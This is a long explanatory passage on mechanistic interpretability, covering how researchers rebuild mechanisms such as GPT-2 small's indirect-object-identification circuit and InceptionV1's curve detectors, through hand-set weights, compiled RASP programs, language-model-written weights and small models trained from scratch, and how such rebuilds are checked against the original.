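# Rebuilding a mechanism found by interpretability in a smaller model, and verifying the result

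## What it means to rebuild a mechanism, and why researchers do it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training objective, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers in this field try to recover that procedure by finding the parts of a trained network responsible for some behaviour and describing what those parts do.

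Such a description can be wrong, or correct but incomplete. Researchers can test it by building a much smaller network, the rebuild, that works as described, and comparing it with the original, the larger network they started from. The two should share the mechanism, meaning the sequence of internal computations by which a network produces a given behaviour.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every position in the text keeps a running vector of this kind, called the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,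 write the update (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention step but before its MLP step. Because the updates add up, researchers can ask how much each part contributed to the final answer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

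The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which are the parts of the model that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position receives, and the shares add up to one. The head then copies a third vector, the value, from those positions in proportion to their shares. A head "attends to" a word when that word receives a large share. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers pass the vector at each position separately through a nonlinear function. Researchers think these layers transform information and retrieve stored facts.

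To learn which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, researchers interfere with the network while it runs. One method, ablation, removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but later components may depend on the usual level of that output, which is why many researchers replace it with its average over a set of reference texts. The average preserves whatever those texts have in common, so the choice of texts affects what the ablation removes.

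Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a network into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a network completing "the capital of France is". A researcher inserts an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the activation carries information about which country the prompt names. The experiment doesn't show why the network answers with a city, because both prompts ask for one.

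*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the meaning of a patching result depends on the direction of the patch. Copying an activation from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the behaviour depends on the original value. Path patching is more targeted. It changes what one component passes to one other component without changing the first component's other effects.

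### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known mechanism that researchers have found with these tools completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the task is done by GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

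"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the mechanism. The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. It is easiest to understand by following the sentence from left to right.

At "went", the word after the first "John", previous-token heads write information about "John" into the residual stream. At the second "John", two classes of heads detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly, by attending to "went", which now carries the information that it followed "John".

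Induction heads appear in many language models, where they usually help continue repeated text. If a text has mentioned Baker Street and "Baker" appears again, an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Baker" and makes "Street" more likely. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the two appear together. In the IOI circuit, however, the induction heads' output acts as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out in detail how this happens.

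Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then move the pointer to the end of the sentence, where the network makes its prediction. They are active at the final "to", place about half their attention on the second "John", and copy two signals from there, one for where the repeated name first stood and one for which name it was. The position signal has the stronger effect. Both signals feed into the queries of three name-mover heads, which attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention away from both Johns and mostly onto "Mary", which receives 0.59 of it on average.

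The remaining two classes are negative and backup name movers. The two negative name movers do the opposite of the regular ones, lowering the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that they keep the network from being overconfident when it is wrong. The eight backup name movers contribute little until the regular ones are disabled. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over.

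To check the account, they replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over other sentences, and the model kept 87% of the logit difference. They computed the averages over sentences with three different names. A name repeats in every ordinary IOI sentence, so averages over those would have preserved that information.

### What goes into a specification

A rebuild starts from a specification, a written description of the mechanism's inputs, intermediate variables, steps and outputs. Wang and colleagues give a short one for IOI, which is to find all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The inputs are sentences from the templates. The intermediate variable is the identity of the repeated name, and the output is a preference between two names at the last position.

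That is enough to build something, but it constrains the builder very little. It would fit a three-line computer program as well as a transformer. It also fits the network in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), which uses one layer and two heads to solve a symbolic version of the task more directly than GPT-2 small does. Somebody who wants the rebuild to work like GPT-2 small must also specify that the network detects the repetition at the second "John", that a pointer to the first "John" travels from there to the end of the sentence, and that this pointer steers the attention of the heads that copy names.

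Even the longer version is incomplete. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task, and they left the reason for later work. The circuit also doesn't explain how the network recognises "Mary" and "John" as names, or how it registers that a name should come next. They computed their averages separately for each template, which kept this grammatical information in place, so the circuit never had to produce it. A rebuild doesn't start with this information, so it must either contain the upstream capability (the ability that supplies the mechanism's inputs) or be given those inputs directly, for instance as a special symbol for each name.

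The three-step algorithm also leaves out the original's mistakes. It never errs on a proper IOI sentence, whereas GPT-2 small does. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of these mistakes, puts GPT-2 small's accuracy at 79.7%. This may be lower than the 99.3% above because of the scoring rule. "Mary" can be more likely than "John" but less likely than some third word, and GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of only 49% on average. A specification has to define which of these outputs the rebuild should reproduce. If it is the most likely token, a rebuild that always gives the correct name could disagree with the original on about a fifth of the prompts.

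Another problem appears with prompts just outside the templates. Suppose a sentence about Mary having a good day is added between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of such cases, so it still ranks them correctly about three times in four. Something in the network must be breaking the tie, and the written algorithm doesn't include it.

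### From specification to comparison

Working from a specification, the builder chooses the task, the data and the architecture. These choices determine how closely the rebuild's conditions match the original's. A network trained only on IOI sentences doesn't need its heads for anything else, while GPT-2 small does. A network without MLP layers can reproduce what the original's MLP layers contribute only by other means.

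The builder then either writes the weights by hand or trains the network. Writing them by hand guarantees that the mechanism is there, but a trained network is only guaranteed to fit its training data, so the builder has to look inside to see whether it uses the specified steps. The builder therefore compares the rebuild with the original in two ways. Behavioural agreement is how closely their outputs match on the same inputs, errors included. Mechanistic agreement is how far the rebuild reaches those outputs through the same intermediate steps.

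The last step is to interpret any mismatch, from which researchers can learn something they did not build into the smaller model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) analyzed how three language models of three to four billion parameters pick up made-up labels from a prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The circuit they found looks up the labels of earlier examples that resemble the new sentence. It also includes a gate, a signal that turns on the lookup once some label has appeared twice.

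The researchers first rebuilt this circuit by hand, writing the weights of a three-layer network that reproduced the lookup and the gate. They then trained a four-layer network with 3.4 million parameters on a synthetic version of the task, in six runs across two mixtures of training data. All six trained networks learned to look up labels, but none developed a gate.

A mismatch like this could arise because the description of the large models is wrong, the small network is too small to contain the missing part, or the part doesn't help with the training task. Gao and Gao suspected the task. In their synthetic data, the lookup always gave the right answer, whether or not a label had repeated, so a gate would have been useless. They changed the data so that prompts without a repeated label had an unpredictable answer, then trained five more networks. Four learned the task, and all four had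 a gate. This is good evidence about when a small transformer forms a gate. It is plausible that the large models acquired theirs for a similar reason, but nobody has retrained a large model to test this.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If a rebuild of the IOI circuit works perfectly, a researcher might draw three conclusions. The first is that the described mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, so a network that detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other will complete these sentences. The second is that GPT-2 small uses this mechanism. The third and strongest is that GPT-2 small needs it, so the behaviour would break down without it.

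The rebuild alone supports only the claim that the mechanism is enough to do the task. An engineer who had never examined GPT-2 small could work out the three-step algorithm from the task, build a network that follows it, and get the same perfect result, so that result doesn't depend on how GPT-2 small works internally. Gao and Gao make the same distinction for their handwritten network, which shows that these parts, wired in this way, produce the lookup and the gate. They add that it leaves open whether a trained model would come to use them.

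Researchers have to intervene in the original model to show that it uses the mechanism. Wang and colleagues did this for IOI with path patching. When they disturbed the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers' attention shifted back towards "John", as the account predicts. Interchange interventions are a stricter version, in which researchers compare each patch's result with a stated algorithm's prediction for the same swap.

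A model can also use components it doesn't need, and the backup name movers are the clearest example. GPT-2 small uses its name movers on every ordinary IOI sentence, yet it performs almost as well with all of them removed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists two assumptions behind many patching results: that the chosen components cover every causal pathway, and that the intervention does not activate dormant parallel circuits. The backup heads give reason to doubt both. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would hurt the circuit and the full model by different amounts. Removing the worst set they found left the two 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the full model must have resources that their circuit lacks.

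Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often shift from one of these claims to another. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind each, and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures loose wording more than false results. In their view, the claim that a part is needed is about what would have happened on a particular input, and establishing it requires a model of what stays fixed when the part is removed. Most experimenters only ablate the part and measure the average damage.

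The word "sufficient" is ambiguous, because the literature also applies it to circuits inside the original model. There, a circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers overwrite everything outside it with activations from a corrupted run. Barez and colleagues note that few circuits are sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. A rebuild is a harder test of sufficiency in one respect, because a separate network can't rely on the original model's other components. Wang and colleagues, for example, left the MLP layers running while they tested their circuit, so those layers could have contributed to the behaviour in ways their account doesn't cover.

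### Why build one at all

Researchers rebuild a mechanism mainly to test whether they understand what they have found. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three stages, which are taking the network apart, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. They complain that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they judge a hypothesis by whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. Researchers might use it to predict what an ablation will do, explain an odd failure, or edit the network. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers should be able to build replacement parts from a good enough explanation, as one team did by substituting handcrafted parts for the curve detectors in an image-recognition network.

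Rebuilding a mechanism is useful because it exposes gaps that a written description can hide. "Find all the names so far" reads like a single step until somebody has to choose the weights that do it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists four parts of a strong case for a mechanism: a simpler replacement circuit that preserves the behaviour, patching that restores the behaviour, ablation that destroys it, and success on examples not used in the discovery.

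A rebuild also lets researchers run experiments that require training a model many times. The small network that Gao and Gao trained has about a thousandth as many parameters as the models they had analyzed, so they could retrain it on different data and with several random seeds. Pretraining a four-billion-parameter model for each experiment would take vastly more compute. Sharkey and colleagues want the field to settle on networks that serve the purpose fruit flies serve in biology. These networks should be open, representative and trainable with little compute, and others should be able to repeat the training process. A trained rebuild can easily meet most of these requirements, but it is much less certain to be representative. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a field that studies only toy models may end up with methods that fail on the systems people worry about.

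The third reason is that a small enough component can be checked completely. Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to keep matching GPT-2 small whichever of its heads they removed. With 26 heads there are about 67 million combinations, even before counting the token positions at which each head acts, so they tested a sample, and only a targeted search found the sets that broke the match. A rebuild with six heads has 64 combinations, so researchers can test them all, and for some very small models they can also prove how the model will behave. These guarantees apply to the original only as far as the two networks agree.

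## Mechanisms written directly into a network's weights

The most direct way to rebuild a mechanism is to choose every weight without training. Researchers have done this by hand and with compilers, which translate programs into a different form. Since November 2026, they have also asked large language models to write the weights.

### Curve detectors set by hand

The handcrafted curve detectors that Sharkey and colleagues cite came from a long study of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies images. In a convolutional network, each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. One of InceptionV1's early layers contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation.

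In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced these curve neurons back to earlier ones that detect lines and simpler curves. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with the strong positive weights along an arc. The later neuron therefore responds most when the early detector fires at several points along a longer curve. The other curve neurons follow the same design at different angles, so a description of one mostly applies to the rest.

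Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used a description of how curve detectors work to build a new network from scratch. Olah wrote the first version, which he calls a clean-room reimplementation in the slides for his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). In software engineering, that term means rewriting a program from a description without copying its code. A short Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to the curve detectors.

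The team compared the two networks by drawing artificial curves at many radii and orientations, showing them to both, and recording how strongly each curve neuron responded. The handmade neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across the range tested.

However, the description covers radius and orientation best. According to *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the same series, the natural neurons respond similarly regardless of the curve's brightness, colour or texture. The handmade neurons lacked this robustness to colour and texture. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights in the original whose role they do not understand, and nobody can deliberately write those into a rebuild.

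The rebuild also depended on the team's list of curve neurons. *Curve Detectors* notes two large gaps in the orientations that the ten neurons cover. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later examined the network with sparse autoencoders, which separate a layer's activations into features that may be spread over several neurons, and found additional curve detectors that fill earlier gaps. Comparing the handmade neurons with the ten natural ones could hardly have revealed these detectors, because the comparison covered only single neurons.

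*Curve Circuits* provides evidence about the original network, which most later work with handwritten weights lacks. The team had read the algorithm from InceptionV1's weights before building anything. *Zoom In* presents the handwritten circuit as one of seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, along with the images that excite the neurons most and the way later neurons use their output. The claim that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm rests mainly on those other observations.

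### Compiling a program into a transformer

Setting weights by hand is slow, but a compiler can set them once someone has written the mechanism as a program. The usual language for transformers is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), which *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes as designed to express what transformers compute. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates RASP programs into transformer weights.

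RASP gives the programmer only operations that a transformer can perform. Operations that change the value at each position separately become MLP layers. A "select" operation compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "the number there is smaller than the number here". An "aggregate" operation averages a value over the marked positions. Select and aggregate together make one attention head, because select determines the queries and keys while aggregate determines the values.

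A program that sorts a list of different numbers needs only four lines:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank    = selector_width(smaller)
match   = select(rank, indices, ==)
output  = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

For each number, the first line marks all the smaller numbers in the list. The second counts the marks, which gives the number's place in the sorted order, starting from zero. The last two lines move each number to that place. For the list 7, 2, 5, the places are 2, 0 and 1.

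To turn the first line into weights, the compiler gives every possible number its own coordinate in the residual stream. The query and key weights of the first head then amount to a table, with a row for each number that might stand at the current position and a column for each number it might be compared with. The compiler enters a large score, say 100, wherever the column's number is smaller than the row's, and 0 everywhere else. An attention head converts scores into shares of attention by the formula

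$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the resulting share. With a gap of 100 between the scores, unmarked positions receive practically nothing, and the marked positions divide the attention equally.

To count the marked positions, the network uses an extra start token, placed in front of the list, that the head always marks. The start token supplies the value 1 and every number supplies 0, so if a number has $n$ smaller numbers in the list, the head outputs $1/(n+1)$. An MLP layer then converts that into $n$. The start token is needed because the head's attention shares always add up to one. If every marked position supplied the value 1, the head would output 1 however many there were.

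| Number | The first head attends to | Output of the head | Rank after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | start, 2, 5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 2 | start | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | start, 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The second head gives a high score where a number's rank equals the index of the current position. The value it copies is the number itself, so position 0 copies the 2, position 1 the 5 and position 2 the 7. The mechanism uses two heads and one MLP layer, and every weight in it has a known purpose.

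A programmer could write the three-step IOI algorithm in the same way, provided the input marks which tokens are names. One head and an MLP layer would count how often each name occurs, and a second head, at the end of the sentence, would copy the name that occurs once. This would complete the sentences correctly, but like the sorting program, it needs heads that can attend to the whole text, because the first "John" has to receive a count of two. GPT-2 small's heads cannot attend to later text, so GPT-2 small has to work differently, and the compiled network would contain nothing like its S-inhibition heads.

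Lindner and colleagues made Tracr mainly for testing interpretability methods. Because a compiled network's mechanism is known in advance, researchers can check whether a method recovers it. Researchers have also used RASP-coded models to calibrate a test of whether two networks are equivalent. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. A method that works when every variable has its own coordinates may fail on a trained network, where the same coordinates often serve several purposes.

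### Weights written by a language model

A compiler still needs a programmer who can express the mechanism in RASP. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of small networks from an ordinary description of the task. They called this weight-space programming. In one experiment, they gave Astra the rules and source code of three simplified Atari games and asked for a network to play each. Astra had to print all the weights in a single reply and could not run code, train the network or test it.

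The best-known result is for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra's network, with 20,486 weights, scored 517. A network of the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning from rewards. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists this result alongside those for the other two games, which are less one-sided.

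| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

With the longer training, PPO came out ahead on Seaquest and slightly ahead on Asterix. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, think the Breakout baseline was weak too. They cite a tuned PPO that reached about 679, though that score may not be directly comparable because the set-ups differed. Astra can therefore write a good Breakout network, but the score of 517 is poor evidence that writing a network works better than training one.

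Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment over three days. Astra's three Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra averaged 66 on Asterix, a little above the MIT figure, and reached 26 on Seaquest, about half the MIT figure. To test whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, they made two new versions of Breakout, one mirrored and one upside down. The network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either, but the networks they requested for the new versions averaged 515, so Astra is unlikely to have copied them from its training data.

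The original Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights, and only six of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, so its units act as on/off switches. In a comparable network trained with PPO, nearly every weight is in use and the typical size is 0.08.

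This design is simple enough to work out from the weights alone. Goworek and colleagues separately gave the weights to Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate the network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The same approach worked on much weaker networks, with the programs reproducing the networks' mistakes. For networks like these, researchers can recover a specification from the weights and test it against the network's behaviour, which is far harder with a trained network of any size.

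It also suggests that the language models first devise a strategy as a program and then encode the program in weights. Older models could already do the first step. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but its network scored only about 31. Astra is the best at translating programs into weights, but its networks still score only half to two-thirds as high as its programs.

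Other replications had the same result. Kundu repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on a different set of control tasks, and every network that the model wrote without feedback or repaired in one reply implemented a known textbook controller. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026), Astra and another Anthropic model each wrote a 253-weight steering network, with 25 simulated trials allowed per model. Both networks had the layered structure of a classical controller and steered a real tractor without intervention, with errors about as large as those of a classical steering method.

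Results were much worse for tasks without a known program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its three attempts averaged 49.6% correct. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0%, and training the same architecture gives 96.7%. Astra wrote detectors for loops, bars and strokes based on the approximate shapes of the digits, but it had no exact rule to encode.

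Writing knowledge directly into a transformer's weights is similarly difficult. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, tested how well language models could write networks that answer four-option science questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 36.1% accuracy when it had to use a two-layer transformer. When it could choose the design, it built a table of facts with a fixed lookup procedure and reached 50.8%, then 54.4% after several rounds of revision. A small pretrained language model fine-tuned on the questions reached 82.1%.

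Recognising any name in any sentence is more like the digit task than Breakout, so a rebuild of the IOI circuit written directly into weights will usually have to be given its names as ready-made symbols.

Language models also remain much better at making new small networks than at changing large ones. On *WeightBench*, a 42-task benchmark (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), the leading models could write working control networks without running them, but could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

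### Written networks and trained ones

If a mechanism works when its weights are written directly into a network, then its description is complete enough to run and the architecture has enough capacity for every step. However, the evidence so far suggests that training often would not arrive at the same weights.

The clearest case is *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), in which language models received the mechanics of an unpublished game and wrote networks that could play unseen levels. The same architectures failed when the researchers trained them from scratch. When the researchers continued training a written network with PPO, a single update removed most of its success, even when the weights had been chosen to withstand noise.

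In Oksanen's results, by contrast, the written controllers were a good starting point for gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce an error. This might be because a steering network's error can be measured at every moment, while a game may give a reward only after a long series of correct moves. *Compiling Known Rules* itself proposes trying tasks with more frequent rewards, so it is too early to conclude that written networks can't be trained further.

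The more basic limitation for interpretability is that most of these networks don't reproduce mechanisms found in trained networks. Astra's Breakout network follows a strategy that Astra worked out from the game's source code, so the fact that it ignores the bricks isn't evidence that a network trained on Breakout does too. Most of the networks that language models wrote in 2026 have the same limitation, because their specifications were known rules, textbook controllers or lists of facts.

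*Curve Circuits* and the handwritten network of Gao and Gao are different because their specifications came from studying larger trained networks. A language model could build such a network if a researcher gave it, for example, a full description of the IOI circuit, including the position of each step and the restriction to earlier text. Rebuilds would then take much less work. The researcher would still have to compare the result with GPT-2 small, because a language model can fill a gap in the description with a step of its own and still produce a network that works.

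## Small models trained from scratch on the isolated task

Researchers who want a small version of a mechanism more often train it than write its weights by hand. They reduce the behaviour to a synthetic task, train the smallest architecture that might solve it, and examine the trained model's internals. Training can find solutions nobody would have thought to write, but the specification of the mechanism affects the weights only through the choice of task and architecture.

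Commenters on *One layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, a 2023 post by Buck Shlegeris, debated whether training a small model on a narrow task is better than studying the same task inside a large network. A commenter from Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), doubted that IOI in GPT-2 small was much more interesting than a model trained only on some version of the task. A researcher from Anthropic replied that they might even prefer the small model. The researcher had once looked for the parts of a language model that do arithmetic, then found that those parts often did mainly other things on ordinary text. Such surprises are less likely in a toy model because researchers can study it on all of its training data, but they can't be sure that it resembles the large network.

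### Choosing the task

A synthetic task usually has a tiny vocabulary. If each name is a single symbol and there are few other symbols, the network never has to learn what a name is. Gao and Gao simplified their label task in a similar way, replacing each English sentence with three symbols from a vocabulary of 48. Each symbol belonged to two of eight classes, and the three shared exactly one class. The network still had to find the shared class, but it didn't have to process English sentences. They also redrew the labels for every prompt so that the network could not memorise which label went with which class.

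If every training sequence follows the same template, a network can solve the task without the mechanism. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, trained transformers on sequences in which a trigger symbol occurs twice. The network has to output whatever followed the trigger the first time, which is what an induction head does. But in the training data, the same number of irrelevant symbols came before each trigger. With three irrelevant symbols, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer is always at position 5. A network can get every training sequence right by copying position 5, but it will fail once the spacing is uneven.

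If the training data contain several spacings, the shortcut needs a separate rule for each, such as copying position 6 when the second trigger is at position 11. Only the sequences with that spacing strengthen the rule, whereas every sequence strengthens the induction head. Kawata and colleagues compare the strongest positional rule with the induction head by the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

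where $q_\ell$ is the fraction of training sequences with $\ell$ irrelevant symbols before each trigger. A single spacing gives $R = 1$, and an equal mixture of spacings from 3 to 8 gives about 0.27. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they proved that training produces an induction head when $R$ is low enough and a positional shortcut when it is too high. The more trigger symbols there are, the lower $R$ has to be. Three-layer transformers with MLP layers and ordinary training showed the same trend, though with a less sharp transition.

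### Choosing the architecture

Leaving out the positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence, is one way to prevent positional shortcuts. But the original model may use positions too. In GPT-2 small, for example, the position of the first "John" is the stronger of the two signals that steer attention away from that name.

Many toy models also omit MLP layers and normalisation. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before each step, which makes each component's effect depend on the size of everything else in the stream. In a one-layer network without MLP layers or normalisation, the logits are a sum of contributions from the attention heads and the token's own embedding, so researchers can see directly what each head adds.

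Omitting normalisation seems to reduce performance only slightly. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from every GPT-2 model, and the largest model's loss rose by only 0.03. The removal changed how the models work, since GPT-2's "confidence neurons" became inactive. Leaving out the MLP layers is a bigger change, because GPT-2 small can't do the IOI task with only its first MLP layer.

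The number of layers limits which mechanisms a model can implement. An induction head uses information that a previous-token head has already moved, so the mechanism normally takes two layers. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough even when the next symbol depends on several earlier ones.

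*Attention with Markov* trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Transformers with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads. Single-layer transformers learned the fixed probabilities of moving from one symbol to the next, and often got stuck predicting only how common each symbol was. Kawata and colleagues got an induction head in a single-layer transformer by including each token's predecessor in the input, which is information a previous-token head would otherwise supply.

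Heads in the same layer can't pass information to each other, but they can do more than look up one token each. Shlegeris's post gives a small example with four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Neither of the first two letters alone helps to predict the last. Two heads in one layer can solve this because each head's attention shares must add up to one. One head attends to B whenever B is present and writes nothing. If there is no B, it attends to C or D and writes T or F respectively. The other head attends to A whenever A is present and writes nothing. If there is no A, it attends to C or D and writes F or T respectively.

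The minimum number of heads needed also depends on their width, meaning how many numbers each can copy. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a one-layer network has to give the answer assigned to a pair of digits. Two heads learned opposite rankings of the digits, and each attended to the digit it ranked higher, so together they covered both. But a single head could also solve the task if its width was at least four.

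The initial weights can affect which mechanism a model learns, even when the task and architecture are fixed. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines a three-layer network with one head per layer that could form any of three induction circuits, and finds that which one forms depends on the initial weights. The experiment restricted training to the components of those three circuits, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The result is still a reason to train a rebuild from several sets of initial weights before describing any one circuit as the circuit for a task.

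### A minimal network for IOI

Rabin Adhikari's *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* applies nearly all of these simplifications to IOI. A sequence consists of a start symbol, two different names, one of those names again, a marker, and the answer, which is the name that was not repeated. For "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". With six names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences. The network has a residual stream of width 8 and no MLP layers or normalisation.

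The network with one attention head failed, giving each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 0.5. The head attended about equally to the first two names and raised the score of each. Adhikari concludes that a single head can't both detect the correct name and copy it.

Suppose a head treats all six names alike and raises the score of every name it attends to. Attending to the second "John" would then favour the wrong answer, so the best it can do is ignore that position, which leaves "John" and "Mary" tied. If the head lowers scores instead, it can push "John" below "Mary", but "Mary" will be no higher than the four names that don't appear in the sequence.

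Two heads in the same layer reached 100% accuracy. Each was half as wide as the single head, so the network had no more parameters than before. Adhikari compared each head's output with the vectors for the correct and incorrect names. One head's output was closest to their sum (an additive head), and the other's was closest to their difference (a contrastive head). The following scores for "John Mary John" are invented to illustrate this.

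| Name | Additive head | Contrastive head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | +3 | +3 | 6 |
| John | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the additive head alone, Mary and John would each have a probability of about 45%. Adding the contrastive head's output raises Mary to about 99%. The real heads separate less cleanly, since the contrastive head's output also has a component along the sum.

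The additive head attends about equally to the first two names and copies both to its output. The contrastive head is harder to explain. On average, it puts half its attention on the third name and most of the rest on the correct name. Adhikari takes this to mean that the head combines positions with context to find the correct name.

However, these averages can't describe what happens in each sequence. In a one-layer network, the attention score for a name depends only on the name and its position. The head must therefore divide its attention between the first two names in the same ratio whether the third is "John" or "Mary", so it can't pick out the correct one. The head could still produce these averages if it ranked the names, like the heads in the digit task, and attended to the higher-ranked name in each sequence. If that name occurred twice, the head would attend to its later position.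 It would then treat some names differently from others, which the labels "additive" and "contrastive" don't capture. Attention patterns for individual sequences would show whether the head works this way.

When Adhikari trained the same architecture without positional embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70%. The network could then use only which names occurred and how often. The correct name occurs once, the wrong one twice and the others not at all. If the heads treat all names alike, their combined score can only rise or fall steadily with the number of occurrences, but choosing the correct name requires the score to be highest for a name that occurs once. The network probably exceeded 50% by treating particular names differently, and Adhikari also suspects that it relied more on the names' own embeddings.

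A two-layer network with one head per layer performed about as well as the two-head network but worked differently. Its first layer gathered information at the third name, and its second layer attended mainly to that position from the marker. To see how the second layer used this information, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries, keys or values.

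| First layer's output removed from | Drop in accuracy | Sequences still correct (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% | about 0 |
| Values | about 93% | about 4 |
| Keys | about 27% | about 44 |

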